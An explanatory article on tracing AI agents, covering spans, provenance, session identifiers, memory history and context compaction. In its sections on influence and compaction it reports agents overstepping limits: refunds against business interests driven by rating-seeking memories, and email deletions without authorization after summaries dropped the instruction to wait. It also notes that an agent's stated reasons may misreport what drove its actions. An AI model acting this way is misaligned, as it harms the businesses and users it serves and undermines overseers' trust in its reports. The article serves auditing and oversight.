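# How tracing records an AI agent's path through a task, and what the record explains

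## What an agent run is, and three questions a record of it can answer

Agent tracing means recording what an AI agent does during a task so that people can later reconstruct, debug or check its work. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model produces text, the surrounding software carries out the actions requested in that text, and the results go back to the model, which chooses its next action based on what it has seen so far. Agents answer customers, edit code and search the web. Their final output often shows little of how they produced it. For example, an agent can reach a correct answer by misreading a source, or end with a polite message after doing something that nobody wanted.

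Agent tracing draws on two older practices. Engineers of distributed systems record how a request passes from one program to another, and the open standard OpenTelemetry describes that path as a trace made up of timed operations. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV-DM, a provenance data model for describing the activities that used or produced a given item. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on both traditions and argue that agents add objects neither fully captures, such as memory items, retrieved passages and the reasons a model gives for a tool call.

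### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. The user types a request. The harness, the ordinary software surrounding the model, combines that request with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and details of the environment to form a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the final message may be the least important product, since the agent may also have rewritten a dozen files.

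Codex sends the conversation so far with every model call, and each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. This helps with tracing because a stored prompt contains nearly all the information the model had at that moment. But a model can handle only a limited amount of text in one call (its context window), so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. After that, the prompts no longer contain the full history, and a person inspecting them cannot read the encrypted item.

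Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, put the loop into symbols. At each pass $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and produces an action $a_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its parameters $\theta$, and $H_t$ is the history available to it. The first observation $o_0$ is the initial input, such as the system prompt or the user's request. Later observations include tool results, retrieved documents and memories. Actions include tool calls and the reasoning text the model writes for itself. The parameters normally stay fixed during the work, so an earlier event can affect a later action only through $H_t$. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution. The same history can therefore produce different actions, so questions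 about causes in an agent are often questions about probabilities.

### Steps, runs, sessions and their records

A *step* is one model call, tool call, memory access or handover to another agent. A *run* is one execution of the agent, from a request to its final response or stop. A *session* is a group of runs that belong to one conversation, user or continuing piece of work. Names vary between products. Bolin's "turn" is roughly a run, and a Codex "thread" is roughly a session. Runs in a session are rarely independent, because the messages and tool calls from earlier runs go into the prompt of the next one.

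A *trace* is the structured record of one run. It consists of *spans*, each recording one timed operation, its attributes, and its parent span (the larger operation it belongs to). A *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of the agent's observations and actions that an analyst reconstructs from the trace. The trajectory leaves out much that engineers care about, such as timings and costs.

Some papers use "trajectory" more broadly. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) includes the agent's internal state at each step, as well as its actions and observations. But a trace contains only as much of that state as the developers chose to log, and it usually omits the computation inside the model. At best, an analyst working from a trace can be sure of the actions and observations.

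### A refund nobody asked for

Qian and colleagues sketch a customer-service agent that does something wrong without failing. A customer asks about a delayed parcel, and the agent, which has a memory of refunds that earned high ratings, issues a refund. Suppose that the agent also looks up the order before it acts. The run then has six steps:

1. Memory read. The memory store returns a note that refunds earned high ratings.
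2. Model call. The model receives the customer's question and the note, and requests an order lookup.
3. Tool call. The order system returns the status: delayed, still in transit.
4. Model call. The model requests a refund for the order.
5. Tool call. The payment system issues the refund and returns a confirmation.
6. Model call. The model writes a message telling the customer about the refund.

No step raises an error, and the customer may well leave another high rating, but the shop has lost money on a parcel that is still on its way. Most methods for diagnosing agents begin with a failed run and look for the faulty step, so they have no starting point here. Qian and colleagues use this case, an illustration for which they computed no scores, to argue for explaining an agent's actions whether or not the run failed.

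### What happened, what influenced it, what justified it

Someone investigating the refund can ask what happened. Good spans are enough to answer this, because they contain the note, the order status, the arguments of the refund call and the confirmation, all in sequence. They also show that the note was part of the prompt at step 4. Wang and colleagues call this relation Use, meaning that the harness supplied an item to a step. Use doesn't establish dependence, since a step may use ten passages and depend on only one. Order in time doesn't establish dependence either, so they leave succession out of their list of relations.

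Another question is what *influenced* the refund. An earlier item influenced an action if changing or removing it would have changed the action or its probability. To test whether the note influenced the refund, an investigator would delete it, run the agent again from the same point, probably several times, and count the refunds. Wang and colleagues separate influence on whether a step occurs from influence on how it turns out, and the refund run plausibly has both. The note may be why there was a refund at all. The order record supplied the order number in the refund call, so it influenced the action too, though perhaps only in its details.

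Experiments provide evidence that memories of this kind can be decisive. For *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case they gave the agent six past experiences, three successful and three failed, and then a new query. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had succeeded before, against the interests of the user or the business. With no memory in the prompt, the rate was zero for every model. This is evidence of influence in the exact sense above, because removing the memories changed the models' actions. However, the researchers wrote the experiences by hand to tempt the models, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often deployed agents behave this way.

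A second experiment by Shao and colleagues is closer to the refund story. They let a simulated service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gather its own memories over 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then abruptly got worse. They attribute the change to an incident they found in the logs between rounds 50 and 60, when the agent granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. The logs establish only that the refund came before the change. The first experiment makes it likely that the refund caused the change, and repeating the later rounds with only that memory deleted would test this directly.

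Neither kind of finding helps determine whether anything *justified* the refund. An item supports a claim or action if its content gives good reason for it, whether or not the agent relied on it. Wang and colleagues have a third party judge this from the contents alone. For an action, the annotator must first write down its precondition, the proposition that has to be true for the action to be justified, and then judge whether the item raises the case for that proposition above a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the shop's rule is to refund lost parcels. The note about ratings is irrelevant to whether this parcel is lost, and the order status is evidence that it isn't. So the note can have caused the refund without supporting it.

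An agent can also make a justified refund for a bad reason. If the shop had a policy page granting refunds for any parcel more than ten days late, and this parcel was twelve days late, the page and the order status together would justify the refund even if the agent had never opened the page. An auditor who checks only whether the refund complied with policy would miss the problem, and the agent would also refund the next customer, whose parcel is two days late.

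Whether an action is judged to be supported depends on the precondition that the annotator writes down. In the service cases of Shao and colleagues, the prompt defined a successful interaction as one with a satisfaction score of at least 90. A note that refunds earn high ratings is a good reason to issue a refund under that instruction, but not under the shop's refund rule. People who disagree about whether an agent's action was justified may therefore agree about every event in the trace and every influence, and differ only on the standard they apply.

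Influence can also change while support stays the same. Shao and colleagues added an instruction that the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide independently from the current context. The average rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, even though the content of the memories gave no better or worse reason for those choices than before.

### Why explanations of a single prediction are not enough

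Existing methods for explaining machine learning models are not enough to explain an agent run. Two of the best known are SHAP, which divides a model's output into contributions from its input features, and LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated one's behaviour near a single input. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that both presuppose a fixed mapping $y = f(x)$, where one can ask which parts of $x$ affected $y$. With an agent, people want to know why it took a particular action, given the tools, memories and earlier results it had, and how that action affected the rest of the run.

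Such a method might well pick out the words of the note if it were applied to step 4 of the refund run. It would not show which earlier run wrote the note, or why the order lookup at step 3 did not change what the agent did. It also would not show whether the agent's action was justified, because a high score only measures influence.

Chaduvula and colleagues tried SHAP on runs of an airline-booking agent. A language model first labelled each run for six kinds of fault, and SHAP then ranked the faults by how much they contributed to a prediction of failure. The ranking was sensible across runs but could not locate what had gone wrong in any particular run. This test is weaker than it may appear because SHAP was applied to the fault labels, not to the text the agent had read. Scores for that text can still be useful for a single chosen action, provided someone has reconstructed the trajectory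 around it.

### Where a recorded relation comes from

Once an analyst starts connecting the items in a trace, the result is a provenance graph: its nodes are recorded items and steps, and its labelled edges are the relations between them. On paper the edges all look alike. Wang and colleagues therefore attach to each edge its origin, that is, how the edge came to exist, and distinguish three origins for relations recorded from an execution. (They keep a fourth value for edges that a program computes from the finished graph.)

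An *instrumented* relation is one that the harness or other running software recorded. Two examples are that the memory note was in the prompt at step 4 and that step 5 produced the confirmation. Anyone with the log can derive these relations again without using judgement. They can be wrong if the logging code has a bug or somebody has altered the log, but not because a reader misinterpreted the run. However, they cover very little. Software can log a cause directly only in special cases, such as when a harness is programmed to start a certain step whenever a certain event arrives.

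An *inferred* relation is assigned afterwards by a person or a model. Examples are "the note caused the refund" and a reviewer's judgement that "the note does not support the refund". The reliability of an inferred relation depends on the method behind it. Twenty repetitions with the note deleted are better evidence of influence than one reader's impression of the log, and a judgement of support is only as reliable as the agreement between people who apply the same threshold. Claims of responsibility are also inferred, because a log can show that one agent sent another a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

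A *declared* relation is one that the agent reported, such as a citation in its answer or a reason in its reasoning text. Wang and colleagues rank these as the weakest. The model that took the action also wrote the report, and nothing in the loop forces the report to match the action. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a memory it never mentions. Wang and colleagues also warn against giving a single accuracy figure for a graph that mixes the three origins, since many easily logged edges could hide poor judgements about causes and reasons.

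Suppose the message at step 6 tells the customer that the refund is compensation for the delay. The log shows that the agent sent this message, but the link from the delay to the refund is only declared. An investigator can test that link by running the agent again from step 2 without the note. If the agent reads the same order status and reports the delay without issuing a refund, then the delay was not enough to produce the refund.

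## What is recorded in a single run

To rerun the refund agent from step 2, an investigator needs the prompt the model received at that step, the tools it could call and the results they returned. These are available only if someone arranged to record them before the run began.

### How software builds a trace

Developers add *instrumentation* to an agent: code that creates spans, which they either write by hand or get from a library that wraps the calls to models and tools. For the refund run it works like this:

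1. The customer's message arrives. The instrumentation opens a root span for the whole run, notes the start time and generates two identifiers, one for the trace and one for the span.
2. The harness is about to query the memory store, so the instrumentation opens a child span. The child has its own span identifier, the same trace identifier as the root, and the root's span identifier in its parent field.
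3. The memory store answers. The instrumentation adds attributes to the child span, notes the end time, closes the span and sends it to storage.
4. The same happens for every model call and tool call. If the agent handed part of the work to another agent (a sub-agent), the sub-agent would get a span under the root, and its own calls would become children of that span.
5. The agent returns its final message, and the instrumentation closes the root span.

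Spans reach storage as separate records, and the viewing software rebuilds the tree by matching parent identifiers. A child span normally closes before its parent, so a program that crashes halfway can leave child spans in storage without their root span.

The program must also pass the identifiers along with any call that leaves it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from the database vendor Greptime, reports that agents and MCP tool servers often produced separate traces with nothing connecting them. If both sides pass the identifiers along in a standard format, the server's span appears under the agent's span for the same call.

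### The refund run as a span tree

With OpenTelemetry's names and invented values, the six steps of the refund run could look like this:

```
invoke_agent service-desk                   INTERNAL  6.4 s
│    gen_ai.conversation.id = conv_81
│
├── retrieval service-memory                CLIENT    0.1 s
│      gen_ai.data_source.id = service-memory
│    * gen_ai.retrieval.documents = [{id: note_17, score: 0.91}]
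│
├── chat model-x                            CLIENT    1.8 s
│      gen_ai.response.model = model-x-2026-08
│      gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 1240
│      gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 38
│      gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
│
├── execute_tool get_order                  INTERNAL  0.3 s
│      gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_01
│    * gen_ai.tool.call.arguments = {order: 5512}
│    * gen_ai.tool.call.result = {status: "delayed, in transit"}
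│
├── chat model-x                            CLIENT    1.6 s
│      gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 1330
│      gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 45
│      gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
│
├── execute_tool issue_refund               INTERNAL  0.6 s
│      gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_02
│    * gen_ai.tool.call.arguments = {order: 5512, amount: 40.00}
│    * gen_ai.tool.call.result = {refund: "confirmed"}
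│
└── chat model-x                            CLIENT    1.9 s
       gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 1425
       gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 90
       gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]
```

The lines with an asterisk appear only if the developers switched them on. Without them, the trace shows that the agent searched its memory, looked up an order and issued a refund, and that every call succeeded, but not which order, how much money, or what the memory contained. Even the asterisked line for the memory search gives only the note's identifier and relevance score. To read the sentence about high ratings, an investigator would need either the full messages of the next model call (another optional attribute, left out of the tree for length) or a memory store that still holds note 17 unchanged.

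All six spans are children of the root. The refund span is not a child of the model call that requested it, because the harness executes the tool after the model has answered. The call identifier, `call_02`, connects the two spans because it appears in the model's output message and on the tool span. If the developers don't record output messages, the identifier appears only on the tool span, and the investigator has to match requests to executions by their timing. This is easy in a run with two tool calls but much harder when an agent makes several at once.

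### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

A shared vocabulary lets one viewing tool read traces from many different agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models, searches and tools, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agents themselves. These are the main operations for tracing an agent:

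| Operation | What the span covers | What it can hold besides timing and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Creation of an agent, usually at a remote service | Agent name, identifier, description and version |
| `invoke_agent` | One piece of work by an agent | The same, plus the conversation identifier and token counts |
| `invoke_workflow` | A workflow whose path the developers fixed in advance | The steps inside it, as child spans |
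| `chat` | One model call | Model requested, model that answered, sampling settings, token counts, reason for stopping |
| `retrieval` | A search in a database or other data source | Data source; optionally the query and the documents found |
| `execute_tool` | One tool execution | Tool name, tool type, call identifier; optionally arguments and result |

Each attribute has one of four requirement levels. A model-call span must always have the operation name and the provider. Some attributes are required only under a condition, such as an error type when the call failed or the conversation identifier when it is available to the instrumentation. Others are only recommended, including the name of the model that responded, the temperature (a setting for how random the model's choices are) and the token counts (a token is a unit of text, typically a word or part of one). Opt-in attributes are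 left out of the record unless someone turns them on.

The provider name is a mandatory attribute, but it can be wrong. It is the instrumentation's best guess, because many companies offer their models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's. A span can therefore name OpenAI as the provider of a model that another company hosts. OpenTelemetry suggests checking the server address and the model names to find out which system handled the request.

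Agent spans come in two kinds. A *client* span covers a call to an agent running as a remote service, for example on AWS Bedrock. An *internal* span covers an agent running in the same process as the program that called it, as agents built with LangChain or CrewAI do. The same instrumentation can usually record every model call and tool call an internal agent makes. With a remote agent, the caller has only the request and the answer, unless the remote service also records spans and passes the identifiers along. OpenTelemetry originally used one definition of `invoke_agent` for both kinds. It later defined each separately and added `invoke_workflow`, a change that Greptime dates to version 1.41 of the conventions.

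The system instructions, the messages sent to the model and the messages it returned each have their own attribute, but OpenTelemetry tells instrumentation makers not to fill these by default, because the text is often large and may contain personal data. Developers who want the content can put it directly on the spans, which suits test environments, or store it separately and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with a lot of data or with sensitive data, because the operator can then restrict who reads the messages while engineers can still see the timings. It has not yet documented a common way to write the reference.

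Recorded content may differ from what the model received, because the conventions allow instrumentation to filter or shorten messages and developers' own code to alter them before they reach the span. An investigator who wants to replay a model call should first check whether any such processing was active.

The conventions are still unfinished. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry's own pages marked them "Development", and a month later Greptime warned that attribute names and structures could change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, that the repository still marked them as Development, and that it had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice left at the old address, mentions the move but not stability. Business Tech Navigator,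 a trade site, was therefore probably wrong to report that the working group had released a stable specification in June. It may have mistaken the move for a release.

Not everyone uses the same names, either. *Why Your AI Agent Is a Black Box*, an article on the trade site DevOps.com, describes three competing schemes: OpenTelemetry's, the OpenInference conventions of the company Arize, and the names individual vendors chose before any standard existed. A company that mixes them can find the same token count under three attribute names. Anyone comparing runs of two agents built on different frameworks has to translate the names first.

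### A recorded run with three agents

*Tracing*, OpenAI's guide to its dashboard for agents, includes a real example of a session with a single turn, or run. A root agent called a tool on an MCP server while one sub-agent executed a command and another fetched documents from Notion, a note-taking service. The turn took 1 minute 37 seconds and used 252,468 tokens. Its trace has 24 spans: 3 for agents, 11 for model responses (which OpenAI calls generations) and 10 for tool calls.

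| Agent | Duration | Generations | Tool calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root agent | 97 s | 6 | 6 | 126,390 | 1,567 |
| Sub-agent A | 24 s | 2 | 1 | 34,075 | 465 |
| Sub-agent B | 21 s | 3 | 3 | 89,304 | 667 |

Only about 1% of the tokens are output. The rest is input, averaging about 22,700 tokens per generation, which fits a loop that sends the conversation so far with every model call. Running time is a poor guide to token use. Sub-agent B finished sooner than sub-agent A but used 2.6 times as many tokens, perhaps because the documents it fetched were included in its later prompts.

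Five of the root agent's six tool calls were for delegation, two to start the sub-agents and three to wait for them. A tool call in a trace is therefore not always an action on the outside world, and the number of tool calls is a crude measure of how much the agent did.

To read such a trace correctly, a reader has to know how the dashboard fills its fields. An agent span's duration includes the work of its sub-agents, but its token count does not. The three token counts therefore add up to the session total, while the three durations add up to far more than the turn took. A blank token count means the number is unknown, not zero. The root agent's MCP call completed in 87 milliseconds, but its Result panel is empty because the dashboard stores MCP responses in the Call panel. Someone checking only the Result panel would wrongly conclude that the tool had returned nothing.

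OpenAI turns tracing on by default for new sessions, and the dashboard shows the recorded inputs and outputs of each step. This is nearly the opposite of OpenTelemetry's default, probably because OpenAI already receives the messages to run the model, whereas OpenTelemetry's instrumentation may send them to a monitoring system that many engineers can open.

### What the trace of a run leaves out

**Message content** is the part most often missing from the record and the easiest to add. Without the messages, an investigator can see that a refund tool ran but cannot fully say what happened or judge whether the order status justified the refund. The investigator also cannot replay the model call exactly.

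**Hidden reasoning.** Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and some providers withhold that text or return only a summary. According to Greptime, the conventions have included an attribute for the number of reasoning tokens since version 1.41. If that number jumped from 200 to 6,000 at step 4, a reader would know that the model wrote much more before requesting the refund, but not whether it wrote about the ratings, the delay or something else. The full text would give clues about what influenced the action, but it would still be the model's own account and would need testing.

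**Model version and settings.** A developer may request a model by a general name and get an answer from a dated version of it. The span of a model call has separate attributes for the requested name and the name of the version that answered, but the second is only recommended. Without it, nobody can be sure that a repeated run uses the same model, so a different result might come from the deleted memory note or from an update at the provider. The same uncertainty arises if the temperature or the list of tools available to the model is missing. Recording the tool list is opt-in because it can be large. A recorded random seed doesn't remove the uncertainty, since OpenTelemetry says only that a seed makes the same result more likely.

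The trace records what the order system returned at step 3, but not what else was in its database or in other outside systems, such as the courier's. Suppose the courier had already reported the parcel lost, but the order system had not yet received the report. The refund would then have been right under the shop's rule for lost parcels, though the agent could not have known it. To judge the outcome, the investigator needs the courier's records from that minute. A live lookup during a later replay might also return a different status, because the parcel may have arrived by then.

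**Sampled and dropped spans.** Busy services often keep only a share of their traces. OpenTelemetry lists attributes, including the operation and the requested model, that should be present when a span opens so that sampling software can use them. But a decision made at that moment can't take into account whether the run will end in a refund. If the software keeps 5% of runs at random, it loses 19 out of 20 improper refunds. Operators can instead hold the spans until the run is over and keep every trace that contains a refund, but this takes more memory and processing. Spans also disappear by accident, for instance when the queue of spans waiting to leave the program is full.

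The absence of a span is weak evidence that nothing happened. A tool call can be missing from a trace because the agent never made it, the sampler discarded its span, or nobody instrumented the tool. The last is common because tools often run directly in the application's own code, and developers using OpenTelemetry have to add spans by hand for any that the automatic instrumentation misses. To show that an agent did *not* issue a second refund, an investigator should check the payment system's own records.

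### Recording from the operating system

When an agent executes a command, the harness typically captures the command's text, what it printed and whether it reported an error, but not what the command did while it ran. Capturing that requires a different kind of recorder. Suppose a coding agent runs a script called `build.py`, which starts another program, deletes a folder and sends a file to a server abroad. If the script prints only "build complete", the tool span looks the same as that of a harmless build.

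The operating system is in a better position to record these effects. To start another program, open a file or make a network connection, a program must send a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. On Linux, an administrator can use eBPF to attach small monitoring programs that log each request with its time and the process that made it. The log covers whatever the script started and requires no changes to the agent's code, so it includes the effects on the machine of tools the developer forgot to instrument.

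Such a log is hard to interpret by itself because a single build can open thousands of files, and the kernel doesn't record which user request or model call the activity belongs to. AgentSight, a 2025 research tool, uses eBPF to capture the agent's traffic with the model at the point where the software encrypts and decrypts it, and to log what processes on the machine do. It then matches the two streams, so a file deletion can appear next to the model response that came before it.

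Operating-system recording adds evidence about *what happened*, and it works best for agents that run commands on a machine their operator controls. It would add little to the record of the refund run, because the payment system is on another company's servers. The shop's machine would log an encrypted connection to a payment address but not the refund itself. For the coding agent, the combined record can show that a deletion followed a model response and came from a process the agent had started, but not why the model generated the request to run that script.

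### Why parent and child spans do not give reasons

Engineers designed spans for questions about time and failure. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, possibly because of the model, a slow tool or repeated attempts. A span tree is well suited to finding the cause because it records the nesting and timing of each step.

The shape of a trace tree doesn't show why the model took each step. In the refund tree, the memory search, the order lookup and the refund are siblings. The tree would have the same shape if the model had ignored the note about ratings and refunded the customer because of the delay, or if it had misread "in transit" as "lost". Greptime writes that agent spans "crack that open", meaning the black box of an agent's reasoning, and labels a model call in one example tree "Model decides to search". But a stop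 reason such as `tool_calls`, with a tool span right after it, shows only that the model requested a search, not what in the prompt led it to do so.

Nesting does capture one kind of dependence, since a child span could not have run as part of a parent that never opened. In OpenAI's example, without the root agent's delegation there would have been no sub-agent B and no documents from Notion. But this is equally true of everything sub-agent B did, useful or not, so nesting cannot show which steps mattered. The tree also doesn't show whether the root agent used those documents in its final message, which took 6 seconds to generate. The message would have the same place in the tree if the root agent had ignored them.

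## What is recorded across a session

An earlier process wrote note 17 to the memory store before the refund run began. If that process was traced, its trace has a different identifier, and parent fields connect spans only within a single trace. Finding the note's origin therefore requires records that connect one run to another.

### Joining runs with a shared identifier

An attribute with the same value in every run usually links the runs of a session. OpenTelemetry calls this attribute `gen_ai.conversation.id`, and its *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* defines it as the unique identifier of a conversation, session or thread. In the refund tree, the value is `conv_81`. If the customer writes again the next day and the chat software supplies the same value, a search for `conv_81` finds both runs.

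Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, is stricter than OpenTelemetry and wants the attribute on every span of a conversation. The refund tree would not meet that standard, because only its root span has the attribute. A search for refund spans within `conv_81` would return nothing, even though the agent issued a refund.

If the identifier is missing from a whole run, the trace is still complete, but a search for the conversation omits that run without any sign of a gap. Reusing an identifier can make separate conversations look like one. For example, if the shop's chat page keeps the identifier in the browser and two customers use the same library computer, a reader may conclude that the agent refunded the second customer because of something the first one wrote.

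Traces often lose the link between an agent and its sub-agents. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a 2026 issue from the developers of Drupal, a website-building system, describes a case where the data existed but was hard to use. Each model-call span had a list of free-form tags, whose prefixes identified the assistant's conversation, the thread an agent shared with its sub-agents, the current run, and the run that had called it. Every dashboard had to parse these undocumented prefixes and rebuild the grouping itself, and the developers had recently added a prefix that no existing tool read.

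The proposed fix copies the tags into standard attributes. When a span has both an assistant conversation and an agent thread, the assistant's identifier becomes the conversation identifier, because the assistant directs the agents. According to the proposal, no standard attribute links a sub-agent's run to its caller, so the fix adds one specific to Drupal.

A shared identifier also doesn't show which agent produced each span. Honeycomb's timeline groups spans by agent name, so a sub-agent that inherits its parent's name merges with the parent, and spans without an agent name appear under "Unknown".

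### Where a run ends and a session begins

Vendors of tracing tools largely agree on the two levels but differ on where each one begins and ends. The table compares OpenAI's terms with those of Google Cloud, AWS (in *Understand observability for agentic resources in AgentCore*), and Langfuse, which makes tracing software.

| Vendor | Name for a run | What one run covers | What one session covers |
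|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Turn, with one trace each | A cycle of work; a message sent after it finishes starts a new turn | An agent's conversation and work, over one or more turns |
| Google | Trace | One request from end to end | One user session, such as a conversation of several turns |
| AWS | Trace | One request and its response, including calls to other agents | A user's whole interaction with an agent, from initialization to termination |
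| Langfuse | Trace | One invocation of the system, typically an API call or agent execution | Any traces the developer groups, such as a conversation or a code change |

Tracing systems that use similar terms can record different things. By default, AWS records spans only for memory resources, and developers have to instrument the agent themselves. With those defaults, the shop could have a span for reading note 17 but none for the refund.

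Langfuse's approach is the only one in the table that plainly fits an agent that isn't conversing with a user. Its example is an agent that reviews code. A programmer opens a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) and revises it several times. Each time the programmer uploads a new version (a commit), the agent reads the changes and the surrounding files, runs automatic checks and posts comments. The pull request is the session, and the agent's review of each commit is a trace.

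The choice of boundary affects which failures a reader will notice. If the agent misses a bug in one review because it never opened the file where a function is defined, the trace of that review is enough to find the cause. If the agent asks for a cache to be added in its first review and removed in its third, each review may look sensible alone, and a reader needs the whole session to see the contradiction. Recording every step as a separate trace would hide the connection between a bad comment and the file the agent skipped, while recording all three reviews as one trace would make the skipped file easy to overlook among hundreds of steps. Some faults are visible only across several sessions, such as an agent never opening test files in any pull request.

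Runs grouped in a session didn't necessarily influence one another. If the review agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, its first review can affect the third only through changes the programmer made in response, or through comments the agent reads again.

### What one run passes to the next

Conversation history is the easiest channel to follow, because a stored prompt shows exactly what carried over.

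Changes to files and other state are harder to trace because a prompt doesn't show which run last edited a file, so a run's record should include the version of each file the agent read, such as a commit identifier or a fingerprint computed from the contents. Outside systems present the same problem. After the refund run, a later agent that looks up order 5512 may refuse to issue another refund because it sees the first one. That agent's trace shows the existing refund, but only the refund run's trace shows which agent issued it.

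Another channel is the summary written during compaction, which replaces a history that has grown too long. Most harnesses ask a model for this summary when the context is about 90–95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a Codex CLI instruction to write a handoff for another model, covering progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps. The instruction also tells the model to be concise, which conflicts with covering all of these. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction typically removes 90–99% of the tokens, with no guarantee that two summaries of the same history keep the same things.

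A reader who has only the summary cannot tell what it left out, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the agent can't either. The record therefore needs to include the text that was replaced, the summary, and the model and instruction that produced the summary. Salle and colleagues wrote the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agents where to find it. This didn't improve the agents' scores over ordinary summaries, but an investigator would benefit from such a file even if the agent never opened it.

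### Following a memory item back to its source

Unlike the other channels, stored memory routinely carries information from one session to another. The refund agent may have learned from hundreds of customers, so the run that led to note 17 probably belongs to another customer's conversation, and searching for `conv_81` will not find it. The memory store therefore needs its own history, with entries for four points in an item's life.

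When a process *writes* an item, the log should record the run, the agent, the time, the source material and what the process did with that material. In their survey, Wang and colleagues want this entry to separate raw observations, extracted facts and the agent's inferences. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) has a compact version that gives each item an origin (such as a document, a dialogue or an inference), a creation time that nobody can change, and a pointer to its evidence.

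An *update* must leave the old version readable. In its formal analysis, *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Ruhan Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) gives items a new identifier whenever they are rewritten or merged. Otherwise "note 17" could mean one sentence in May and another in August, and a trace from May that recorded only the identifier would later point to text the agent had not seen.

At *retrieval*, the log needs to include the query, the items returned, their versions and relevance scores, and whether each item was still valid. For *use*, software can record which model calls included the item in their prompts and which actions followed. Determining whether the item influenced those actions requires testing.

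For the refund example, such a log might look like this, again with invented values:

```
note_09   written     run 2207   by service-desk
          source: order status, customer rating
          "Parcel lost. Refunded under policy. Rated 5/5."

note_12   written     run 2541   by service-desk
          source: order status, customer rating
          "Parcel lost. Refunded the same day. Rated 5/5."

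note_17   merged      job 88     by memory-cleanup
          source: note_09, note_12
          "Refunds earn high ratings."

note_17   retrieved   run 3120   score 0.91
          query: "customer asks about a delayed parcel"

note_17   in prompt   run 3120   steps 2, 4, 6
```

The run trace covers only the last two entries, but the earlier ones change the diagnosis. Both original refunds were for lost parcels, which the shop's rule allows, and the service agent recorded them correctly. A clean-up job then merged the notes and dropped the condition that made the refunds right. Even if the shop deleted note 17, the job could write the same sentence again next week. The shop can also search the log for every run that retrieved note 17 to get a list of refunds to check.

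Few existing systems keep a full history of this kind. Every memory system in the survey by Wang and colleagues had at least partial support for recording writes and retrievals, but none fully handled conflicts between items or checks against evidence. Security tools that track information flow handled both better, but they show how the current run uses an item, not the item's past. *MoM* (2026) proposes building the memory on a provenance ledger, so that an agent can ask whether something it stored is still valid.

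### Rules that disappear in a summary

A summary of an agent's context can keep the task but omit a condition on how to do it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Zhiqi Wang, Yichi Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 sessions in which an agent running on gpt-oss-120b was asked to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarized it, and a scripted user message such as "continue" told the agent to go on but did not authorize any deletion. The agent never deleted an email before the summary, but it deleted emails afterward in 30 sessions.

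The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. Unauthorized deletions followed in 28 of the 75 sessions where it was lost (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). When the scripted user repeated the instruction right after the summary, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. So losing the instruction explains many of the deletions, but perhaps not all. In one session the researchers show, the summary also changed a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional mail and spam, and repeating the instruction doesn't correct that.

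How often this happens depends heavily on the setting. In a larger test by the same group, an average of 17% of planted instructions survived compaction. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions and found 81% of them in the next summary. The gap is probably due to differences in set-up. The larger test mostly used small open models, and many of its histories were unrelated conversations joined together, with the instruction given once at the start. Users' constraints in real coding work are part of the task and more likely to come up again.

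The losses in the real sessions were also uneven. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, and that prohibitions are lost more often because the work can continue without them.

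Repeated summaries make this worse, because each is written from the previous one. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. Summaries omitted an average of 0.9 rules after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth. Omissions varied widely by model, from an average of 2.73 rules per summary for GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

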